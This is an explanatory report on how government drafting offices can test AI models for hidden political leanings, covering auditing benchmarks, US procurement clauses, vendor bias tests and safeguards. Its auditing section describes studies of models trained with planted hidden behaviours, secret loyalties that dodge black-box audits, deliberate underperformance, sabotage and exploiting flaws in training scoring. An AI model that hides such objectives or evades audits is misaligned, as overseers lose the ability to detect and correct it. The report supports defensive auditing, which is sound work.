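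Open weights let a ministry keep using the same version of a model and test it on confidential bills without showing them to the developer. The ministry can also examine the model's internal calculations, which commercial services normally don't allow.

A language model's internal calculations produce long lists of numbers. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks these lists into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable subject, such as taxation or criticism of government. If features linked to one political idea are active while the model drafts an apparently unrelated clause, an auditor has reason to look further into that idea.

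*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. It used 56 versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation in discussions of specific legislation, and another was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

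The table gives the results for one of the models that were sceptical about AI regulation. This model belonged to the group that was easiest to audit.

| What the auditor could use | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 1 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder features | 8 |
| Conversation and written descriptions of internal activity | 14 |
| Conversation and a large batch of varied prompts, with the first words of each reply supplied | 15 |
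| Conversation and a large batch of varied texts for the model to continue | 15 |

The features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the auditor asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. But the last two methods did better without inspecting the model's internals. Across all 56 models, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the batch of texts to continue, the best result of any method. Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped the auditor with some models but made it less successful with others, partly because it followed false leads.

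A ministry without specialists would therefore gain more from trying a wider variety of prompts than from inspecting the model's internals. Open weights still help, because whoever runs the model can always write the first words of its reply or have it continue a plain text, which a commercial chat service may not allow.

Comparing two versions of a model can show what training added. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who compared models' internal activity before and after further training. This identified the subject of the training much more accurately than questioning the models did. A ministry that trains a model on its own statutes can make this comparison because it will have both versions. To study the developer's post-training in the same way, it needs the base model, which not every developer publishes. The comparison would also miss any leaning that the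 base model already had.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) instead compares a model with models from other families. The researchers planted three objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, the feature linked to the planted objective ranked first. However, none of the reference models shared these objectives, and the researchers knew which prompts would bring them out. Every model in the comparison might share a preference for independent regulators, and that preference would then not stand out.

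### Audits for trained-in objectives

AuditBench grew out of auditing games, in which one team trains an objective into a model and another tries to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues (summarised by Sheshadri and colleagues), four human teams used auditing tools on a model without being told its hidden objective. Three discovered that the model was exploiting flaws in how its training scored answers.

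*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set a stricter standard. Teams of three or four people had to find models that were deliberately underperforming. To win, a team had to be at least 90% confident that each of these models was underperforming on purpose, no more than 50% confident that any other model was, and able to give evidence that a referee could follow. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary access to the models was not enough to identify the underperforming ones.

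Automated auditors have done well on easier cases. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations at once. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two normal ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

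*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors with ordinary access failed to detect a model's secret loyalty to a politician when they didn't know which politician it favoured, and rarely detected it when they did.

A clean audit is therefore weak reassurance. Suppose a ministry sees a 5% chance that somebody planted a leaning in its model, and that its audit would find a planted leaning 35.5% of the time, the AuditBench rate for conversation alone. If the audit never accuses a clean model, the chance that remains after it finds nothing is:

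(0.05 × 0.645) ÷ (0.05 × 0.645 + 0.95) = 3.3%

With the best method's rate of 58.0%, it would be 2.2%. Both figures use average success rates, but success varied widely with how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across the auditing tools, it ranged from 51% for the easiest group of models to 22% for the hardest.

A finding that a model has a hidden leaning would need just as much care. Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a normal model. A ministry could estimate this by including in its audit a few models it has no reason to suspect and hiding their names from the auditors.

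### Deliberate and unintended leanings

Most of the leanings that researchers have measured need no plan to explain them, because ordinary training text and raters' preferences could produce them.

Some deliberate political instructions to models are public. Dunn quotes a system prompt instructing xAI's Grok to "avoid giving any answers that are woke", and China's content rules require developers to control their models' political output. There is much less evidence of anyone secretly planting a leaning to influence legislation. Dunn spoke to a person who had been involved at the highest level in the British government's use of AI and who took seriously the risk that models could reflect their owners' politics. But Dunn's account of model-written text in an act of parliament includes no case of anyone planting a leaning in a law. The laboratory experiments show that secretly planting a leaning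 is technically possible, but they are not evidence that a supplier has done so.

Deliberate training can also produce unintended leanings. CrowdStrike could not establish why politically sensitive words made DeepSeek's code worse, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure programs. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's values also unintentionally taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association affected the code it wrote.

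A drafting test cannot show whether a leaning was intended, because a 45-point gap between a model's drafts and national statutes looks the same whatever caused it. Intent still affects how a ministry should divide its effort. Nobody has tried to hide an unintended leaning, so repeated drafts on the right subjects will usually expose it. Finding a planted one may require a specialist audit, which could still fail. Most offices should start with the ordinary tests and reserve the specialist audit for bills that a foreign government or the model's developer would have a strong reason to influence.

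## Contract terms, vendor disclosures and drafting rules

A supplier can tell a ministry things that testing may not reveal, such as the contents of its system prompt. A contract can also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model. The United States has published the fullest set of such requirements, written for its own agencies.

### What US agencies can ask for

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that federal agencies buy. In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies how to apply them.

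The first principle is truth-seeking, which means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality, which means a model should be a nonpartisan tool and its developer must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

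The word "intentionally" matters to a drafting office because it means the rule doesn't cover unintended leanings. If a model's drafts nearly always create an independent regulator because its training text contains many of them, its developer has arguably not broken the rule.

Agencies must ask a vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. A model card typically describes a model's training, known risks and test scores. An agency that needs more can ask for further disclosures, several of which would be useful to a drafting office in any country.

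| Optional disclosure | What a drafting office could learn |
|---|---|
| System prompts, especially on matters open to interpretation | Whether a hidden instruction already settles a choice point |
| Types of output that filters restrict | Which options the model might refuse to draft |
| Training done outside the United States, and where | Whether the product is built on another country's model |
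| Changes made to comply with another government's rules | Which subjects might carry an official position |
| The vendor's bias tests and their methods | Whether the vendor has tested anything like drafting |
| Changes made by a vendor that did not develop the model | Whether the product differs from the model that others have tested |

Another state would replace "the United States" with its own name. The fourth row would then cover China's content rules for a Chinese model, and any changes made to satisfy M-26-04 for an American model.

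The memorandum advises agencies not to require sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. A drafting office loses little by accepting the same limit, since its own drafting test doesn't need the weights.

Who sells the model may matter more, because agencies often buy through resellers, and the US Office of Management and Budget accepts that a reseller can pass on only what the developer is willing to share. A small state buying the same way has less bargaining power than the US government, but it can ask for copies of the documents the developer has already prepared for US agencies.

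Agencies should make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, if the agency ends the contract after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, the vendor pays the cost of removing the system. The memorandum exempts national security systems and models obtained under a free open-source licence, though agencies should check open-source models before using them. It expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

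### A contract clause from the Energy Department

M-26-04 leaves the contract wording to each agency. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an 8 May letter to its contracting officers, includes a clause for them to insert in contracts. It doesn't yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts.

The clause is stricter than the memorandum in one respect. By default, the system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whether or not the developer intended it to. The contractor must test for such bias, using pairs of opposing prompts where feasible, and give the government a summary on request. If the government finds systematic bias, the contractor must correct it at no extra cost.

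The contractor must also give advance written notice of changes likely to affect neutrality, check every year that the system still complies, and describe the system prompts if asked. When a contractor breaks the clause, the department sends a notice and sets a deadline for fixing the breach. If the contractor misses that deadline, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or move to terminate the contract.

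The clause leaves out two of the optional questions in M-26-04, one about training abroad and one about changes made for foreign governments. These are the questions a buyer of a foreign model most needs answered. The department may have seen less need for them because the same letter tells officials to prioritise American-developed AI.

A drafting office would also struggle to enforce the neutrality promise. Suppose the office's test shows that the model's drafts create independent regulators much more often than the state's statutes do. The supplier could reply that independence is good regulatory practice, not an ideology or viewpoint, and a court might agree. Promises that anyone can check are safer. For example, the supplier could agree to keep the same model version available for the life of a bill, disclose every system prompt, give 30 days' notice of changes and let the office publish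 its test results.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has a separate AI contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Contractors have seven days to tell the government about a material change that materially increases bias, according to Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause also reserves the government's right to run its own automated tests. It overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The override is worth copying because a vendor's standard terms may restrict testing or allow changes without notice.

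### Who decides what is neutral

A government that requires neutrality has to decide what counts as neutral, and its definition can itself be politically slanted. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, made this objection with three other organisations in August, when the GSA's draft still contained the Unbiased AI Principles. They argued that terms such as "objectivity" were not defined in a way that developers could measure. Because the government would judge compliance by its own benchmarks, an administration could press developers to change their models to suit its politics.

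The policy's origins lend the objection some support. The executive order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of ideological bias, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, called such programmes the order's main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). An article in Lawfare argues that the administration tolerates other biases. Its author belongs to one of the groups that warned the budget office that buying xAI's Grok would violate the order's neutrality requirement.

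The administration says the rules keep ideology out of models and make them more reliable. The memorandum's text partly supports this. It bans no particular model and mostly requires documents, and Axios found that it resembles ordinary rules for high-risk contracts, with "woke" appearing only in the order's title. The GSA also softened its proposed clause in June, dropping a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Companies still objected to the principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*), and the final clause mostly abandons them. It requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" towards factual and objective answers.

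These changes do not fully address EPIC's point, because an official still decides which content is ideological. Under the final clause, the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time.

If a developer retrains its main model to satisfy the US government and sells the same model everywhere, foreign ministries get the change without asking for it. The developer could avoid this by instead giving American agencies a separate system prompt. No published test seems to have compared models from before and after the memorandum, so it is unknown whether it has shifted any model's leanings. A foreign ministry can ask its supplier whether the model was changed in response.

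Any state that copies the American clause will face the same objection at home, that a minister who defines neutrality for a drafting tool can define it in the governing party's favour. If the contract names a reference for neutrality, such as the state's statutes of the past ten years, the opposition can at least see what the ministry means by the term.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

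M-26-04 allows agencies to ask for a vendor's own bias tests, and two of the largest developers have published theirs. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), covering 100 topics drawn from American party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative.

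A model judge, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative questions did.

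OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate on political subjects must be higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts conversations touching on politics, policy or social issues at 5.75% of American use of its Claude app. If ChatGPT's share were similar, and all the biased responses fell within it, the rate on those subjects could reach about 0.17%. That is still low, but it depends on the same model judge and the same idea of bias.

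Anthropic tests models for political bias with paired prompts that ask for help with opposing positions, such as an essay supporting each party's health policy. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) covers 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A pair counts as even-handed if both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

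Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. When GPT-5 graded the same answers, it agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that the two models sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but never did what the user had asked. They disagreed most about Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on which model graded it.

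*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run by software, reports a higher score for the latest Claude models, with Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all at 99% in October 2026. The site could not find how many prompt pairs Anthropic used or which model graded them. It also ran 36 pairs of its own, graded by another developer's model. The two Claude models it tested were even-handed on 34 to 36 of them, and a repeat test found stronger signs of uneven answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from Claude. The sample is so small that even a perfect 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

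### What these tests offer another state

Both tests are built mainly on American politics. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not assess other countries' debates. OpenAI began with American English and reports early signs that the main kinds of bias are consistent across regions. But these kinds describe how an answer is slanted, not which policy it favours, so a model could cover one side too generously in both Ohio and Latvia while favouring different policies in each. The topics also leave out matters that dominate politics elsewhere, such as which languages a state should recognise or how far it should follow EU law.

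A ministry could fix the choice of topics by writing new prompts for its own country, and Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions for others to adapt. But a paired test would still not measure which option a model picks when the brief leaves the choice open, because the user chooses the side in each prompt. A model that argued equally well for letting a minister appoint the regulator and for giving that power to an independent commission would get full marks, even if it chose the commission in nearly every draft when the brief didn't specify. OpenAI's test is closer to what a ministry needs because it also penalises one-sided answers to neutral questions. But a clause on appointments has to pick one answer, so it cannot be balanced in the way an explanation can.

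Even where the scores are relevant, they may not apply to the product a ministry buys. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its consumer app, which includes instructions to be even-handed, and found that system prompts can appreciably change the result. Customers who build their own tools on Claude don't have to follow those even-handedness standards. OpenAI left web search out of its test. The scores are useful for ruling out a model that helps one side much less than the other, a real risk for an office that drafts for whichever party is in power, but the office needs its own drafting test for choice points.

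### European law and parliamentary guidelines

The EU's AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The heading on justice and democratic processes covers tools that help judges interpret the law and apply it to a case, and tools intended to influence elections or how people vote. Legislative drafting is not listed, so a system that helps a ministry write a statute does not need the risk management, record-keeping and human oversight that the Act usually requires of a system that helps a court interpret one. The European Commission can add uses under the existing headings, so drafting could be added later.

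Other parts of the Act apply less directly to drafting tools. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, which could show a ministry roughly where a model's training text came from but not which regulator its drafts tend to favor. The Act also requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An explanatory note that officials have checked would therefore probably need no label.

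The Inter-Parliamentary Union's voluntary 2024 guidelines for AI in parliaments call for openness about how a parliament uses AI and for human oversight of the results. A parliament could meet both requests by announcing that a model had helped with a bill and having a lawyer check the text, but members would still not know which provisions came from the model. The guidelines are also written for parliaments, not ministries.

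A more useful disclosure would be a short table attached to the bill, listing each matter the drafting brief left open, the option used in the text and the person who chose it. If Kingsland's city manager had needed to fill in such a table before the vote, the terms that nobody could later explain would have stood out. A named official would also have to defend the 72-hour deadline, rather than just confirm that somebody had read the bill.

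### Safeguards in the drafting room

An office can adopt several working rules without anyone's permission. The evidence for them is uneven, and nobody seems to have tested any of them with professional drafters working on a real bill.

| Rule | What it can do | Nearest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle choice points before using a model | Turns an open choice into an instruction | Models usually followed clear instructions to argue for a side in the Swedish writing study | Officials may not notice every choice |
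| Have the model list alternatives | Shows that a choice exists | Roy Lee's trials in Guernsey, where even the best model missed many topics | The model still selects and describes the options |
| Use models from several developers | Exposes choices on which they differ | Models in the same trials found different topics | Models often share a leaning |
| Keep prompts and drafts | Shows later who chose what | Kingsland's chat history let a journalist compare laws with their first drafts | Prevents nothing by itself |

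Settling the policy choices before the model starts drafting is probably the most effective rule, because it leaves no open choices for a leaning to influence. But the decision has to bind the drafter. Many participants in the budget experiment with slanted chatbots changed allocations they had already made, so a private note of an official's view is weak protection. A written instruction from the minister is stronger, because the drafter can't change it without going back to the minister.

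Officials can settle only the choices they notice, so it is sensible to prepare by asking a model to list the choice points. If the office's lawyers write their own list first and then ask the model what they missed, the model can add options without narrowing the lawyers' view from the start. Asking for the strongest objection to each option may also help, though the objections could be slanted too.

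Comparing drafts from several models helps to find omissions, but agreement between them is weak evidence that a choice is right. Suppose three models from different developers each put an independent commission in 90% of their drafts of the data protection bill. If the office takes one draft from each, all three will agree about 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). A leaning that the models share would produce the same agreement, so an official could easily mistake the leaning for evidence that the commission is the right answer. The risk is realistic, since American and Chinese models took very similar positions in the *IssueBench* essays.

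Disagreement between models is much more informative than agreement, because it shows where competent drafts can differ. The office should send those matters to the minister rather than let the majority of models decide. Where all the models agree, it should still check the point against its own list.

Records are easy to keep if the office uses one approved account and automatically saves every prompt, first draft and model version. Auditors can use them to measure how much of a model's text remains after review and to trace where a provision came from. Staff may move to private accounts if they fear that each experiment will become public, so the office needs a clear rule on who can read the records and when. At Westminster, even a basic log of when staff use Copilot would be an improvement.

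### Domestic and openly built models

A state can also avoid depending on a foreign developer. In September 2025, two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, and published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data.

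The GSA's final clause distinguishes an "open-weight model", whose developer publishes only its parameters, from a "fully open model", whose developer also publishes its code and data. With the data, an office can investigate the cause of a leaning instead of guessing at it. If a fully open model such as Apertus kept writing a 72-hour deadline into data protection bills, a researcher could count how often that deadline appears in the training text and in which countries' laws. A state with enough computing power could also remove some of that text and retrain a small version of the model to see whether it wrote the deadline less often.

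Apertus is a domestic model for a Swiss ministry. Swiss law governs its developers, and no foreign supplier can withdraw it or change it without notice. A ministry elsewhere can get most of this practical control by running a copy on its own servers. According to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts, similar concerns motivate the European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set "sovereignty" requirements for cloud services that public bodies buy.

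There is little evidence that domestic models have different leanings. The Norwegian and Spanish models that Chen and colleagues tested voted much like the others, and Malaysia's NurAI, which is built on DeepSeek, kept some of its Chinese positions. No published experiment seems to have compared the choices Apertus makes when drafting laws with those of American or Chinese models.

A small country's model may well share leanings with foreign models because it still learns mostly from foreign text. Its developers may also use foreign models to write or rate sample answers, which can pass those models' preferences into the new one. Apertus's developers tried to guide its answers on contested subjects with a charter that draws on Swiss values such as consensus-building. Such a charter might change how the model discusses a referendum without changing who gets the power to appoint a regulator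 in the laws it drafts.

Switching also has drawbacks. Apertus is much smaller than the leading commercial models and will probably make more legal mistakes, which take up reviewers' time and may distract them from its policy choices. The national government could also influence a national model. A ministry that pays for the next version could ask for training that favours strong ministers, and civil servants would then use that model to draft the laws that limit ministers' powers. The opposition could check published training data and instructions for such a change, provided that somebody outside the government has the money and skill to do it.
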